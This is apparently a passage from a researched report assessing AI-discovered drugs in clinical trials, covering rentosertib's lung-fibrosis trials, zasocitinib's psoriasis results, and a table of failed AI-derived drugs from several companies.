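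*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate. By the company's figures, cited in *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* (林, 2026), a report for Yicai, the same work takes four and a half years by traditional methods, about three times as long. Insilico also claims to have cut the cost from $674 million to $2.6 million, but the $2.6 million covers only one project that went well, while the $674 million for each drug that reached the market includes a share of the cost of many failed projects.

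After a phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a small phase II trial in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the company randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. The trial mainly tested safety, but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath.

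On the highest dose, this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, while on placebo it fell by 20.3. AJMC, a medical news site, gives ranges of 10.9 to 185.9 for the first figure and −116.1 to 75.6 for the second. The difference between the averages is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from these ranges shows that anything from slightly below zero to about 250 would fit the data. The highest dose also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate the benefit. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

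The result is encouraging but could still be due to chance, and the investigators called for longer and larger trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a phase III trial, which will compare a daily dose with placebo for a year in about 320 patients.

Rentosertib's trial was small for a lung fibrosis drug. In October 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb announced results for another lung fibrosis drug, admilparant, from a phase III trial with about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 60 milligrams clearly slowed the loss of lung capacity, while the effect of 120 milligrams was not statistically significant. Admilparant was not presented as an AI discovery, and it is further along than rentosertib.

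Insilico's trial may still be large enough. If half of the 320 patients get the placebo, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The effect in the earlier trial was about 0.65, so the new trial would probably still succeed if rentosertib were half as effective as it looked. This assumes that patients' results vary as much over a year as over 12 weeks. They probably vary more, although the difference between an effective drug and the placebo also has more time to grow.

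AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, 37 months after the first dose. That is about twice as long as Insilico took to choose the target and design the drug. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, said in September that the company was a bit nervous, and asked whether some AI method could predict phase III results. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, replied that there are good models of atoms and proteins but none of patients.

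A successful phase III trial would be the best evidence so far that AI can find a new target that matters to patients. A failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because by Chancellor's figures 45 per cent of drugs fail in phase III anyway.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals inside immune cells. AI wasn't needed to find this target, because Bristol Myers Squibb already had a drug against it, deucravacitinib, which reached the market in 2022. At the end of that year, Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus for $4 billion, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.

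Takeda tested zasocitinib against placebo and an older pill, apremilast, in two phase III trials. Pharmacally's *Takeda's Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results* reports that about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 30 per cent on apremilast and 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. A third trial compared it with deucravacitinib. The table shows the share of patients whose skin was completely clear after 16 weeks. The figures for the first two trials come from PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*, and the number of participants comes from Dermatology Times.

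| Trial | Zasocitinib | Rival pill | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First placebo trial (693 people) | 33.4% | 2.9% (apremilast) | 0.7% |
| Second placebo trial (1,108 people) | 25.2% | 4.3% (apremilast) | 1.1% |
| Direct comparison | 36.5% | 13.9% (deucravacitinib) | – |

Zasocitinib and deucravacitinib have the same target, so the difference between their results in the direct comparison must come from the molecules and their doses. Stein Gold, who led the trial, explains the difference in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) by saying that zasocitinib acts more selectively on TYK2 and blocks the inflammatory signal for longer. If she is right, designing a better molecule can do much more than get a drug through phase I, and good molecules can't be neatly separated from good biology.

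It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Nimbus relied heavily on simulated physics, and no second team of chemists worked on the same target with the same budget but without the software. The trials do support the broader claim that better computation can lead to a noticeably better medicine when the target is already known.

The zasocitinib trials also test Amodei's idea that drugs with large effects will need only small, quick trials. A trial needs only about eight patients per group to distinguish a 70 per cent response rate from a 12 per cent one, but Takeda's phase III programme included nearly 3,000 patients. The company needed many more people to look for side effects and to show that its pill was better than existing ones, which doctors and insurers also want to know.

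pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects a decision in mid-March 2027. That would be about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound and 11 years after the first simulations, slightly faster than the 12 to 15 years OpenAI gives for a typical drug.

### Drugs that failed

Several of the best-known AI companies have had worse luck.

| Company | Drug | Disease | What happened |
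|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Seemed safe, but showed little sign of working |
| Recursion | REC-2282 | Neurofibromatosis type 2, which causes nerve tumours | Recursion stopped work on it |
| Recursion | REC-3964 | Gut infection with *C. difficile* | Recursion stopped work on it |
| Exscientia | DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Seemed safe, but went no further than phase I |
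| Exscientia | A drug that blocks the A2A receptor | Cancer | Exscientia gave up after a competitor's data disappointed |
| BenevolentAI | BEN-2293 | Eczema | Did not work in phase II |
| Verge Genomics | VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Went no further than an early trial |

REC-994 was Recursion's lead drug. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's shares fell by more than 10 per cent after the trial results in September 2024, and Santoro adds that Recursion dropped the drug the next year when the early signs of benefit did not hold up. Recursion photographs huge numbers of cells and uses AI to spot compounds that make diseased cells look healthier. This approach depends on how well the cells represent patients, so the failure fits Scannell's warning about poor preclinical models, though a single drug can't confirm it.

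*When Innovation Becomes Narrative*, a sceptical blog post, lists the other two Recursion drugs and points out that some of the company's surviving programmes came from Exscientia, which Recursion bought. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures, Exscientia stopped developing its cancer drug because of data from a human trial of a competitor's drug. The data showed that the target was probably a poor one, and no improvement to Exscientia's own molecule would have helped.

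The same review reports that BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its staff after its lead drug failed. Verge's software picked the target for its ALS drug, VRG50635, so that drug is a closer parallel to rentosertib than most of the others. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks.

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so seven failures don't show that AI is bad at finding drugs. If the 75 drugs in the 2024 study had only the usual chance of success, about five would eventually reach the market and 70 would fail. Even if AI tripled that chance, about 60 would still fail. The failures do rule out the strongest claim some of these companies used to make, that their software could reliably pick drugs that would succeed.

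### How much this says about newer AI

Companies found all of these drugs with AI far weaker than today's. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, the year AlphaFold solved most single protein structures, and Insilico designed rentosertib before language models could plan an experiment. The drugs' trial results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

The newer systems may be better at choosing targets, because they can use the genetic evidence and old trial results that earlier software mostly ignored. But some of the data they need isn't available. Tian Zhenglong, who helps run the central research institute of Shanghai Pharmaceuticals, told the forum where Ren and Levitt spoke that companies are especially unwilling to share data on failures. This also makes AI drugs look more successful than they are, because people hear more about drugs like rentosertib, which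 reached phase III, than about the ones that failed.

Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and few of the resulting medicines have got past phase II, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). Bender and colleagues call the evidence of clinical benefit "disappointingly limited". Slow trials explain much of this, since a drug that entered phase I in 2021 and took the median ten years would not be due until 2031. Primack and Rychlewski respond that many of AI's supporters had promised to shorten those timelines.

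A more promising use of AI is in a phase III cancer trial by Moderna and Merck. AI chooses which features of each patient's tumour to target, and the patients also take an existing cancer drug. The companies have announced that the trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from coming back or spreading. Because the targets are chosen separately for each patient, a single trial tests hundreds of the AI's choices, though only on average and only within one kind of treatment.

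Santoro expected the first real phase III evidence on AI-designed drugs by the end of 2026, but apart from the zasocitinib results, most of it will come later. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in two phase III trials of 786 people each and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029. The company used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer, so that patients need an injection only every six months, but the target was again well known.

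Evidence about the AI of 2026 will take even longer to arrive. If Anthropic's first drug enters human trials at the end of 2028 and phases I and II take the usual four years in total, the company will learn whether the drug works in patients around the end of 2032.
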